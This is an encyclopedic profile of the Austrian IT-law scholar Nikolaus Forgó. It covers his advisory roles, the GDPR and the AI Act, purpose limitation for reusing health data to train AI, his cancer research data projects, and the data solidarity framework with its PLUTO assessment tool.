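# Nikolaus Forgó on AI law, data protection and European regulation

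## Career, public offices and the two EU laws at the centre of his work

Nikolaus Forgó is an Austrian legal scholar who works on information technology law, especially data protection. He has been professor of IT and intellectual property law at the University of Vienna since October 2017 and heads its Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. He also sits on the Data Protection Council and the AI Advisory Board, which advise the Austrian government. Neither can issue binding orders, so his influence in Austria is that of an adviser and teacher. It rests on his long career in a fairly small field, the commentaries he has co-written or co-edited on the two European laws described below, and his extensive work explaining the law to the public.

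### From legal theory to data protection

Forgó studied law and philosophy in Vienna and Paris and received his doctorate in law in 1997 for a dissertation on legal theory, according to the University of Luxembourg's short biography, *Nikolaus Forgó*. *Recht sprechen. Zur Theorie der Sprachlichkeit des Rechts* (Forgó, 1997) dealt with the linguistic character of law. Its main title means both "speaking law" and "handing down judgment". Throughout the 1990s he was an assistant at the Vienna law faculty, where he also looked after the computers.

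Forgó's two interests came together in the 1990s, in seminars that the legal theorist Friedrich Lachmayer gave on the semiotics of law, which treats law as a system of signs. In a footnote to *Von der Bedeutung des Netzwerkens in der frühen Rechtsinformatik in Österreich*, a history of early legal informatics in Austria, Forgó and Holzweber write that the seminars decided Forgó's career because he saw there that questions about legal information are questions of legal theory, and vice versa. Legal informatics, the discipline that grew out of this idea, covers the use of computers in legal work and, in the wider sense common in German-speaking universities, the law that governs computers and data.

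The older generation had been trying since the 1960s to find out how much of the law a machine could handle. In the early 1970s the Federal Chancellery, with help from IBM, built an experimental database of constitutional law, a forerunner of the online system in which Austrians now look up their statutes. Lachmayer led the project's working group on the theory of norms. He and the lawyer and statistician Leo Reisinger then tried to turn statutes into flow charts. The nine articles of the constitution on how parliament passes a federal law produced 3,548 possible sequences of steps. Reisinger distinguished a computer that finds the law, which looked feasible at least in theory, from one that applies it, which ran into very great difficulties. When the two men presented their method in 1974, the Justice Ministry noted that the practitioners in the room had probably come away more confused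 than before.

In 1998 Forgó founded a postgraduate programme in information and media law at the University of Vienna, which he still heads. Lachmayer taught on it and advised it from the start. Two years later Forgó moved to Germany. The curriculum vitae on the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó* page gives 2000 to 2017 for his chair of IT law and legal informatics at Leibniz University Hannover, but only 2007 to 2017 for his time heading its Institute for Legal Informatics; some shorter biographies do not distinguish the two periods. From 2013 to 2017 he was also a director of L3S, a Hannover research centre where computer scientists work on the web and on AI. In the same years he was the university's data protection officer, and from 2015 also its chief information officer, so he had to apply data protection rules in a large organisation. His work on data protection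 in European medical research projects also began in Hannover.

His research and advisory clients have included the European Commission, the German Research Foundation, the German Ethics Council and several German and Austrian ministries. An older copy of his University of Vienna publication list, *Publications Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó*, has 333 entries. Many were co-written or co-edited, so it is often hard to tell which sentences are his.

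Forgó hosts the podcast *Ars Boni*, which his department produces. The name comes from a Roman definition of law as the art of the good and the fair. radio.at lists its subjects as digitalisation, media, law and social crisis, particularly the Covid-19 pandemic. By January 2026 it had reached episode 611. Episode 610 was a conversation with two lawyers from a digital rights institute about the European Commission's plan to simplify its digital legislation, or to deregulate, as the episode notes add in brackets. Episode 611 covered Austria's late implementation of an EU directive on cybersecurity. He also appears in the popular press. In June 2026 the Kronen Zeitung's *Forgó* (2026) presented a podcast interview with him on Europe's place in the AI race, under the headline that "we" are simply not playing in the first league.

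### The GDPR and the AI Act

Almost everything he writes about current law concerns one of two EU regulations or the gap between them. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without a national statute, though states usually have to set up the authorities that enforce it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It governs the processing of personal data, which means any information about a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. Processing includes collecting, storing, reading, passing on and deleting data. The main duties fall on the controller, the company, authority or person that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a cloud firm that stores a hospital's files, acts on the controller's instructions and has some duties of its own. A controller needs a legal basis for processing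 personal data, such as consent, and a further justification for sensitive data such as health records. It must also follow certain principles, including purpose limitation, which bars it from further processing data in a way incompatible with the stated purpose for which it collected them. People can demand to see their data, have them corrected and, in some cases, have the controller erase them. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each member state has an independent supervisory authority, in Austria the Datenschutzbehörde, which hears complaints and can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Austria exempts its own public authorities from these fines. Anyone who has suffered damage from a violation can also sue.

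The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has more in common with product safety law. It came into force on 1 August 2024, as Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* page notes, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act takes a risk-based approach, so duties grow with the risk that the legislators attributed to a type of use. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness, are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses the system in business or public administration,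 has fewer duties. The Act mainly requires disclosure for chatbots and artificially generated images, and very little for most other software. Separate rules apply to the makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which others build their products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those makers, while national market surveillance authorities oversee most other systems. Fines for a banned practice can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Austria has been slow with its part. According to News.at's *Pröll* (2026), the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, was still negotiating with his coalition partners in late November 2026 over an office that would take complaints about AI.

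The two laws often apply to the same project. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on its patients' records needs a justification under the GDPR for that use, and it may also be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. The GDPR gives the people described by the data rights against the controller, while the AI Act regulates the system and mostly sets requirements that companies must meet before anyone has come to harm.

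### The two advisory offices

Forgó joined the Data Protection Council (Datenschutzrat) as an expert member in July 2018, two months after the GDPR began to apply. The Council advises the government on data protection policy and comments on draft laws. The Datenschutzbehörde, not the Council, hears complaints and imposes fines. The Council is also not a branch of the European Data Protection Board, where the national supervisory authorities sit together, although his University of Vienna profile, *Nikolaus Forgó*, gives the Council's English name as the "Austrian Data Protection Board".

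The AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat) existed before its legal basis did. The government presented it on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). Two days later RTR, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, named members in a presentation, *128. Mobilregulierungsdialog Kuenstliche Intelligenz* (2023), and noted on the preceding slide that the planned AI service desk still had no statutory basis. Parliament's lower house approved the law on 31 January 2024. The board's legal basis is section 20c of the KommAustria Act, the statute on Austria's media authority, and it applies from 1 January 2024 according to JUSLINE's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*.

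Section 20c places the Board at RTR, alongside the service desk, and gives it four tasks. It informs and advises RTR and the ministers who deal with AI about current developments, including ethical and social ones. It follows the technology inside and outside the EU and assesses what it means for Austria. It helps ministers and RTR decide which questions to take up first. It also advises the government on drawing up and carrying out the national AI strategy. The Board may adopt recommendations, but the section does not oblige ministers to follow them or reply. The chancellor appoints three of the eleven members and the finance minister eight, for four years. Members can claim travel costs and expenses, but the section provides no fee for their work. RTR receives 700,000 euros a year from the federal budget for the service desk and the Board together.

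Digital Austria names the eleven original members. Besides Forgó they are:

- Horst Bischof (Graz University of Technology), the chair
- Jeannette Gorzala (AI Austria), the deputy chair
- Markus Fallenböck (University of Graz)
- Sabine Köszegi (TU Wien)
- Bernhard Moser (ASAI, the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence)
- Clara Neppel (the engineers' association IEEE)
- Walter Peissl (Austrian Academy of Sciences)
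- Carina Zehetmaier (Women in AI)
- Erich Albrechtowitz (Federal Chancellery)
- Verena Krawarik (the news agency Austria Presse Agentur)

One of the eleven, then, comes from the government that the Board advises.

Forgó very probably still sits on the Board in late 2026. His university profile listed him as a member in October 2026, and a four-year term that started in December 2023 would run until the end of 2027. The Board still existed in October 2025, when Schreiber (2025), in *Der AI Act …und seine unmittelbare Bedeutung für Unternehmen*, listed looking after it among the service desk's jobs.

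An older body with a similar name, the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz), began work in October 2017. Coeckelbergh writes in *policy advising* that he sat on it from 2017 to 2021. Its white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (November 2018), lists nine members, including the Vienna legal scholar Erich Schweighofer but not Forgó.

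On 7 October 2024, between a general election and the formation of a government, the Board issued a joint recommendation with FORWIT, the council that advises the government on research, science, innovation and technology. FORWIT's *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024) carries the signatures of Thomas Henzinger, who chaired FORWIT, and Bischof, for the Board. It is the Board's text, and it does not show which parts Forgó wrote or whether he would have put them the same way.

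The two bodies begin by noting that none of the leading AI companies is European. They want the next government to put the opportunities first and to address the risks "accordingly". They first demand that the government completely rewrite the 2021 national AI strategy, which predates the spread of large language models, and then agree an implementation plan with every ministry. They also call for a state secretariat for digitalisation with enough staff to coordinate the rest of the government. An independent national centre would train teachers, officials and employees, and give schools, universities, companies and public offices access to computing power. They want Austria to join every European AI initiative, from the start if Europe decides to build a "CERN for AI", and to persuade global AI companies to open research sites in the country, as Zurich and Munich have done. The last of the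 seven points concerns public trust, media diversity and defence against hybrid threats.

The fourth point comes closest to Forgó's field. Austria had just adopted a data strategy, and the two bodies want it to use technical means to reconcile open data for training AI with privacy. They mention differential privacy, a method that adds measured random noise to the results of a computation, so that the output barely depends on whether a particular person's record was in the data. (They classify it as cryptography, though it is a statistical technique.) The recommendation leaves open who may use the data, for which purposes and on what legal basis, which are questions a lawyer would have to ask before differential privacy is of any help.

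Some of this has happened, and Austria again has a state secretary for digitalisation, Pröll. The strategy has taken much longer. Before the recommendation came out, Digital Austria had promised a revised version for 2024. On 19 November 2026 Pröll presented an AI agenda with 15 fields of action and invited the public to comment on it online. According to APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), the aim is now a coordinated national strategy in the first half of 2027.

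## Purpose limitation and the reuse of personal data for research and AI

Hospitals, shops and tax offices usually collect personal data to treat patients, deliver parcels or assess tax returns, and the idea of using the data to train AI comes later. Under the GDPR, such secondary use must comply with the principle of purpose limitation. Much of Forgó's work on medical research since his Hannover years deals with how researchers can comply, or how they can arrange their data so that data protection law does not apply.

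### What the rule requires

Article 5(1)(b) GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bans further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. A purpose is specific enough if people can tell from it what processing to expect. According to a 2013 opinion of Europe's supervisory authorities, summarised in Mondaq's *Neither too general so as to be meaningless*, "marketing purposes" and "future research" are not specific enough without more detail.

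The ban on incompatible processing allows data to be used for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, read the provision as a two-step test in which the controller asks whether the new use has a different purpose and, if so, whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries and later trains a recommender system on them has changed the purpose.

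After a change of purpose the controller can ask for consent or rely on a statute that permits the new use. Otherwise Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least these factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
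- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller observes Article 89(1). That paragraph requires technical and organisational safeguards, and it requires researchers to use data that no longer identify anyone whenever they can achieve their aim that way.

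Purpose limitation does not depend on consent. A hospital can treat an unconscious patient without consent, but it still may not pass the patient's file to an advertiser. Data minimisation is a separate principle, which limits the data to what the purpose requires. A hospital that trains a commercial product on only two hundred well-chosen scans may satisfy minimisation and still breach purpose limitation.

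### Big data and the 2017 chapter

*The Principle of Purpose Limitation and Big Data* (Forgó, Hänold and Schütze, 2017) starts with how big data analysis works. Analysts search large data sets for correlations, and some of the most useful ones are unexpected. A company therefore may not know what it will later use the data for when it collects them, which is when it has to state the purpose.

The three lawyers trace purpose limitation from the European Convention on Human Rights through two Council of Europe resolutions of 1973 and 1974 to the OECD's privacy guidelines and Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty. The EU adopted the rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

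Forgó and colleagues reject naming the analysis itself as the purpose, because a company that merely announces it is collecting data for any possible big data analysis has not specified a purpose. Funta and Kohlenz likewise doubt that "machine learning", which technical writers treat as a neutral method, is specific enough. They also distinguish between training, validating and applying a model, since each stage can bring a further change of purpose.

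The Directive listed no criteria for compatibility, so the supervisory authorities supplied them in their 2013 opinion. They also insisted that a controller cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal basis for it. According to the 2017 chapter, the GDPR still requires controllers to specify a purpose, but it now sets out the compatibility test in the law itself, gives research and statistics a new privilege, and requires no separate legal basis for a compatible use. This last exemption comes from recital 50, in the preamble, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, especially for health data.

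Commercial users gain less from these changes than one might think. The privilege for statistics looks made for big data, but recital 162 confines it to aggregate results that nobody uses for decisions about particular people. A bank may count defaults by district. Once it scores an applicant with the result, it is back at Article 6(4). Forgó, Hänold and Schütze want to reconcile big data with the principle, and do not propose to drop it. (Forgó also covers these provisions in the article-by-article GDPR commentary that he wrote with Lukas Feiler and Michaela Nebel.)

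### The cancer research projects

Forgó had met the same difficulty a decade earlier. ACGT (Advancing Clinico-Genomic Trials on Cancer), an EU-funded project, set out to link clinical records with genetic and imaging data from hospitals in several countries. According to *Post-genomic clinical trials* (Graf, Desmedt and colleagues, 2008), which Forgó co-authored, most breast cancer patients receive chemotherapy or hormone treatment to prevent the cancer from spreading, yet 70 to 80 per cent of those who do would have survived without it. Doctors hoped to use genetic markers to identify patients they could spare the side effects, but researchers needed data from many patients to find those markers.

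*A Data Protection Framework for Transeuropean genetic research projects* (Claerhout, Forgó and colleagues, 2008) explains why neither of the usual legal solutions, consent and anonymisation, worked. Researchers develop new methods during a project, and a consent form broad enough to cover them all may be too vague to be valid. A precise form forces hospitals to go back to patients years later, when some can no longer answer. Anonymisation fails because genetic data are unique, so anyone who holds the same person's data in another database could match the two. Doctors who want to follow the course of a disease also need to know which records belong to the same patient.

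The ACGT team combined pseudonymisation with contracts. Before a record enters the network, software at the hospital replaces identifying details with a code. It can also turn birth dates into relative dates and remove names from free text. The hospital keeps the research copy in a separate database from the treatment records. A trusted third party provides the software and holds the key, so nobody can trace a code back to a patient without its help, and the rules allow such tracing only for therapy. All participants sign contracts that permanently forbid them to match records to identify someone. A body within the project, called the Data Protection Authority, concludes the contracts, audits the participants and can penalise them. It is also the network's only controller, and everybody else processes data on its behalf.

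From this, Claerhout and colleagues drew the bold conclusion that, for researchers without the key, the data are "de facto anonymous" and data protection law does not apply. They relied on a recent opinion of the supervisory authorities, but if de facto anonymity failed, they would fall back on the patients' consent and then on the research exemptions in national law. This caution was sensible because, by their own account, nobody can anonymise genetic data completely, so the protection depends in good part on a promise not to try to identify the patients. In a German article on the same kind of arrangement, Arning, Forgó and Krügel write that it protects privacy effectively without obstructing medical progress. They are judging the design, and the 2008 paper reports no test of how well it worked in practice.

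According to Eurice's *p-medicine*, the later p-medicine project aimed to build an infrastructure for personalised medicine, including the secure sharing of large pseudonymised data sets. By then Forgó sounded more weary. In *My Health Data* (Forgó, 2014), the slides for a talk under the same EU grant, he lists as lessons learned that informed consent is "not a universal solution", that anonymisation is not one either, and that everybody has an opinion and is willing to blame the lawyer. To show what people agree to, he quotes the terms of an online games shop, which gave it an option on the immortal soul of anyone who ordered on 1 April 2010.

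Forgó complained that the 28 member states had 28 interpretations of the research exemption. The Commission's draft of the GDPR would have allowed research without consent if anonymous data were not enough and the researchers pseudonymised the data properly and stored the key separately. Parliament preferred consent, with national exceptions for research of high public interest, which Forgó expected to leave everything unclear. The final text has no general consent requirement for health research, but it leaves a good deal to national law. *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* gives the example of which pseudonymisation methods are sufficient.

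In Vienna, the focus has moved from cancer databases to AI. The University of Vienna's *Current projects* page lists Forgó as project lead, presumably for the university's share, for projects on AI-supported treatment of solid tumours (2021 to September 2026), machine learning for precision imaging (2023 to 2027) and privacy-compliant health data for AI development (October 2023 to December 2026). A project on synthetic health data, which imitate real records without copying them, runs until 2029. In June 2026 the university started AIM-SAFE, a project on AI agents for clinical reasoning.

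### A hospital with old scans

Suppose a public hospital in Vienna has ten years of chest scans that its doctors took to diagnose and treat patients. It now wants to use them to train a model that finds lung tumours. Training is a new purpose, so unless the hospital has every patient's consent or a statute that allows the training, it must assess under Article 6(4) of the GDPR whether this purpose is compatible with the original one.

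The purposes are fairly closely linked because both concern diagnosis, though the model will help future patients and not the people in the archive. The context is mixed. Patients hand over their data under medical confidentiality, but those of a university hospital may well expect it to do research, especially if the admission papers mention it. They would hardly expect a software company to receive the scans. The nature of the data weighs against the hospital, because these are health data and the image files usually also carry a name and date of birth. The consequences should be mild as long as nobody takes decisions about the archived patients, but the data could leak or pass to a later owner who wants to use them differently. Safeguards are the one factor the hospital can still improve. It can strip the file headers, replace names with codes, leave the key with a third party, train on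 its own servers and forbid re-identification by contract.

On balance, the in-house project looks compatible with the original purpose, but selling the scans to a manufacturer for general product development does not. Others could reach a different conclusion, because Article 6(4) doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries. The hospital assesses its own case first, and the supervisory authority or a court may later reject that assessment.

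If the project counts as scientific research, the hospital can rely on the privilege instead. Research is defined broadly in Recital 159 and includes technological development and privately funded work, but a routine software update would hardly qualify. The hospital must then consider whether anonymous scans would be sufficient. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, scans count as anonymous if nobody could re-identify the patients without disproportionate time and effort. If the hospital needs to link scans to later diagnoses, it will probably have to keep a code. The privilege establishes only that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. For health data, the hospital still needs a justification under Article 9, which for research is usually a national statute such as Austria's Research Organisation Act. It also has to inform patients of the new purpose before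 the project starts.

*Practices and Attitudes of Bavarian Stakeholders Regarding the Secondary Use*, an interview study from the Covid-19 pandemic, found respondents in Bavaria generally unwilling to use the research exemption, for legal and ethical reasons, although they also felt that the strict handling of patient data undermined important research. Austria handled the same problem during the pandemic through an intermediary institution. According to *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe*, the public health institute set up a Covid-19 data platform within weeks, with a formal application process under a scientific advisory board.

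### Changes since 2025

The idea of de facto anonymity returned in September 2025, when the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them, under code numbers, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the Board had not told these people about Deloitte. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Whether they are personal data for a recipient depends on whether it has means of identifying someone that it is reasonably likely to use. For the Board, which could still identify the people who wrote them, the comments remained personal data, and it should have named the recipient when it collected them, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The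 case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

This partly confirms what Claerhout and colleagues wrote in 2008. A university laboratory that receives coded scans and has no realistic way to obtain the key may now be outside the GDPR. The hospital that sends them is still covered, so it must justify the transfer and tell its patients about it. The ACGT network as a whole would have found it harder to argue that it was outside the GDPR, since it deliberately kept a way to trace data back to the patient.

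The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, goes much further. It came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other holders will then have to make many categories of health data available through a national health data access body. Applicants need a permit for one of the purposes listed in the Regulation, which include training and testing AI systems, and they work on the records in a secure environment. Patients can opt out, but nobody has to ask them first. The Regulation forbids using the data for advertising, decisions about job offers or setting insurance premiums. Another institute, or a company, could therefore obtain access to the Viennese hospital's scans with a permit. Protection would then depend less on each patient's control and more on common rules, which is also in line with data solidarity.

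The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR to declare research compatible with the original purpose regardless of the Article 6(4) factors, and to confirm that developers can rely on a legitimate interest when they train AI. The old problem that doctors may need to find a patient again also remains. In a submission to a European Data Protection Board consultation, Mediceus (2026) asks for pseudonymisation as the default wherever researchers may have to contact patients about a vital discovery.

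### Abandon the rule, keep it or extend it

Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in 2016 that big data and the internet of things had made purpose limitation untenable and that it "will have to be abandoned". They would ask instead whether the controller has a legitimate interest in what it does with the data. In *Regime Change?*, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) argue on economic grounds that big data needs data that companies can reuse for different purposes "over and over again". The weakness of Moerel and Prins's proposal is that the controller would judge its own interest, and people would lose the only advance statement they can hold it to.

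Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, reply that complying with the law requires less sacrifice than its critics suppose. They cite experiments in which additional data improved personalised search, recommendations and image recognition by ever smaller amounts, and others in which systems kept good accuracy even after researchers shuffled entries between user profiles. They also acknowledge that using less data can harm some groups of users more than others, and that removing a person's data from a trained model requires substantial resources. Even a small improvement may be worth a lot to a company, however, and their evidence mainly concerns minimisation. It shows that a company can often manage with less data, but not whether a hospital may use its scans for a new purpose.

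Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that purpose limitation should also apply to trained models. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to recognise depression from voices, using properly anonymised data from patients who volunteered. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurer, who runs it on callers to its hotline. The GDPR does not prevent the sale, because an anonymous model contains no personal data. It does cover the insurer's use of each caller's voice, but callers who want insurance have little choice but to consent. They therefore want to allow the training, use and transfer of a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains on a data set, even an anonymous one, would have to prove where it came from and what it was collected for.

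The gap is real, and *EDPS v SRB* may have widened it, since more recipients can now argue that the data they hold are anonymous for them. The ban on insurance uses in the Health Data Space narrows it again, although it is less clear whether the ban still applies to a model once it has left the secure environment. But read strictly, the proposal would also forbid the tumour model, because doctors took the scans to treat particular patients. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier offer "medical care" as an example of a model's purpose, which would allow the tumour model, but a purpose that broad raises the old doubt about whether it specifies anything. The 2017 chapter is closest to Biega and Finck because it keeps the rule and looks for flexibility within it.

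### Chatbots and other people's data

Purpose limitation presupposes that people know who has their data and why. Forgó doubts that this holds for free online services. In an interview with the lawyer Günther Leissler for *A glimpse into the future* (2019), he remarked how quickly everyone had got used to paying for "(seemingly) free services" with data. Leissler also asked about a woman who announces a friend's pregnancy on Facebook without the friend's knowledge. Forgó answered that this was of course unlawful and pointed to the Court of Justice's *Lindqvist* judgment, in which the sensitive detail was an injured foot.

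He has since applied the point to AI. In *We should not be afraid of AI*, an interview in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, he warns that users of free AI systems hand over data in return for the service, often data about other people. His example is a user who uploads family photographs and asks the system to guess everyone's age. The GDPR does not apply to purely private activities, so the user may be doing nothing unlawful. The provider cannot claim that exemption, and it now holds pictures of people who never dealt with it and do not know how it will use the pictures. Forgó calls the dilemma very difficult to resolve, particularly when the company is based in a country such as China and does not much care about the GDPR.

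## Data solidarity, public value and compensation for harm

Data protection law gives rights to the people the data describe, yet data can also harm people who never supplied any. Suppose an analyst finds that people who buy sports goods online default on their mortgages more often. A bank can then charge a customer more because she bought running shoes, even though she was not in the data set. Although she has rights over the record of her purchase, she has no say over the study. *Data Solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that Forgó co-wrote, uses this example to argue that individual control over data, though still necessary, is not enough.

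### Three pillars and five authors

Data solidarity is the proposal that societies share the benefits and risks of data use collectively and fairly. Under its first pillar, governments would make it easier to use data where the public gains a lot and the risks are low, by removing red tape or paying for the work. Finland's permit authority Findata comes fairly close to this. It gathers health and social records from their various holders, so researchers no longer have to ask each one. Prainsack and colleagues still object that it charges 250 to 3,000 euros for a permit and treats companies the same as non-profit applicants.

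Under the second pillar, which concerns harm, governments would ban data uses with unacceptable risks. People still harmed by data use would get help, even if nobody broke a law or they cannot show who caused the harm. Under the third, companies that profit from data would return part of the money through taxes or through agreements like those between mining companies and local communities, though according to the white paper it is much harder to identify the community a data company affects. The ICT&health interview *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* criticises the European Health Data Space for specifying very little about how companies that use its records should share their profits.

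The concept is mainly the work of Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna and the white paper's first and corresponding author. In 2011, she and Alena Buyx defined solidarity as a practice of supporting others in whom people recognise a relevant similarity. The idea of special bodies for harm mitigation comes from a 2020 article by Aisling McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack. Forgó and Łukasz Szoszkiewicz, of the law faculty in Poznań, brought legal expertise, and the white paper has a long chapter on UN, EU, Chinese and Indian law. It does not specify who wrote which part, but it credits outside contributors for the Chinese and Indian material. The same five people co-wrote a two-page summary in The Lancet Digital Health, *Data solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022). The contents page of Kettemann (2025), *Recht der Digitalisierung I*, lists El-Sayed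 first for the German version.

### Consent and ownership

Consent lets a person allow or refuse the use of her own data. The white paper gives several reasons why this protects her less than it seems to. People who have to agree to terms several times a day stop reading them, and some important services are closed to anyone who refuses. In practice, a right to control one's data also becomes a duty to look after it, which some people can do better than others. And consent cannot help the customer with the running shoes, because other people gave it.

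Data solidarity keeps individual consent in medicine, insurance and consumer matters, and adds decisions that communities make together, such as which parts of life nobody should record. It does not require people to share data, and refusing data to a powerful company can be an act of solidarity. Data solidarity weighs the benefits of a use against its risks, whereas purpose limitation compares a new use with the purpose for which the data were collected.

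Ownership would go further than consent, since an owner can sell a thing and exclude everyone else from it. The white paper rejects individual property in data and would give the property rights, including the right to sell and destroy, to nations, communities or commons (groups that own and manage a resource jointly). This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because the same text warns against putting personal data under a property-like regime and says that states have been part of the problem. Giving these rights to a nation would usually mean giving them to its state, and a state's right to sell its citizens' data is hard to reconcile with protecting their privacy.

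### Sorting data uses

The GDPR gives some types of data, such as health records, special protection. Prainsack and colleagues think the risk lies in how data is used. Even a list of people with landlines can harm someone on it if an insurer has found that having a landline correlates with illness. They therefore ask how much public value a use is likely to create and how risky it is. The uses in this table are invented.

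| Type | Public value | Risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | A health institute uses pharmacies' weekly sales of fever medicine, without customers' names, to spot flu outbreaks | Support it |
| B | Low | Low | A bakery chain uses loyalty cards to decide which shops get poppy-seed pastries | Allow it, but return part of the profit to the public |
| C | High | High | A charity links women's shelter records with phone locations to learn where victims of violence lack help | Stop it unless the charity can reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
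| D | Low | High | A gambling app works out which users have just lost their jobs and sends them free bets | Ban it, with fines that deter even large companies |

Help for people who suffer harm should be available in all four cases. The charity's project is risky because a leak could lead a violent man to his former partner. If counts by district are enough for the study, the risk falls and the project moves to Type A. (The white paper says Type B, probably by mistake, since the benefits do not shrink.)

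A more serious problem is that the definition, taken literally, makes Type C impossible. The white paper says that a use creates significant public value if it plausibly has clear benefits for many people, for society or for future generations, and if nobody is likely to suffer significant and undue harm. A use with a high risk of such harm, as in Type C, therefore cannot have high public value. The scheme makes sense only if "public value" in the table means benefit alone.

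Real cases can also be hard to classify. In 2016 DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, announced a project with a London hospital trust to build an app that helps doctors manage acute kidney injury, and received millions of patient records for it. Many people would call this Type A. Critics feared that DeepMind would train other models on the records or that its parent company would link them with other Google products. The white paper does not classify the case and calls for a more detailed assessment.

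Horn, Merchant and colleagues (2024) note in *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships*, a workshop paper co-written by Prainsack, that somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Even sympathetic readers set the limits differently. *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system* (Baumann, Maia and Weinberger, 2025) applies the three pillars to fitness trackers and health apps. In its summary of the scheme, taxes or shared control of platforms can deal with uses that are both beneficial and risky. The white paper, however, would stop such a use if the risk stayed too high, whatever tax the company paid.

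### PLUTO and who sets the weights

PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, is a free online questionnaire from the University of Vienna that came out in October 2023. Forgó's part in it was probably small, because the tool's own page (El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues, 2023) lists him in the recommended citation but not among the seven people who developed it.

The tool has 25 questions about the organisation that uses the data, the benefits, the risks and the safeguards. They include who will mainly benefit, whether marginalised groups face an elevated risk and whether the organisation can stop at once if it discovers harm. Answers carry points that count towards either the risk or the benefit score. For example, an organisation gets plus two if it has a procedure for answering public requests for information and minus two if it doesn't. Large, well-funded organisations generally start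 at a disadvantage. The calculation leaves out "I don't know" and free-text answers.

PLUTO then rescales both totals to run from −1 to 1, based on the lowest and highest possible totals. If the benefit answers could add up to anything between −10 and 30 points, a use with 10 points would land at 0, the middle of the scale. The two scores together place the use in one of the four types, and the user gets advice on how to improve the result. Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) report in *PLUTO*, a paper on the tool's design, that an early version put too many uses into Type C, even when testers deliberately gave answers that should have led to another type. Adjusting the scale solved this, but it also means that the border between a good use and a bad one depends partly on how the scores are scaled.

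Experts chosen by the project set the points, and the team publishes the points with reasons. Of the 42 specialists the team contacted, 16, mostly academics, commented on drafts, and 24 experts went through the questions at a workshop in Berlin. So for now, a fairly small group decides what counts as public value. Koesten and colleagues call the tool a prototype and say a rural community, for instance, could change the questions and weights to suit its own idea of public value. That would be more democratic, but two communities could then reach opposite results about the same project. The team also does not intend scores from different fields to be compared.

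Twelve non-specialists tested the tool on an invented company, Diagnosys AI, whose diagnostic service was designed as a Type D case. They found the tool very easy to use, although several first took "benefit" to mean the company's profit. One participant liked that the user "does not have to make any ethics judgments". This should concern the developers a little, because those judgments are built into the tool's weights and users may not notice them. The tool's page does warn against basing any decision on the score alone.

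Because the weights are public, a company can also work out which answers will give it a good score. The team accepts this, since PLUTO is for self-assessment and the result has no consequences. A regulator that used the score to award permits or public money would have to check the answers. Prainsack and Forgó applied the idea of public value to AI regulation in a 2024 article in Nature Medicine.

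### Should companies pay people for health data?

In an earlier Nature Medicine article, from October 2022, Prainsack and Forgó argued that companies should not pay individuals for their health data. The University of Vienna's *Why paying individual people for their health data is a bad idea* summarises the article, and the white paper, which cites it, sets out the reasoning in more detail. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

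1. Payment for data matters most to people who need the money, especially where they have to buy health care, housing or education privately.
2. Wealthy people would therefore pay for such things with money, and poor people with their data.
3. Privacy would become a service that only the wealthy can afford, and inequality would grow.
4. Data owe their value partly to society, which pays for the education and infrastructure behind them.
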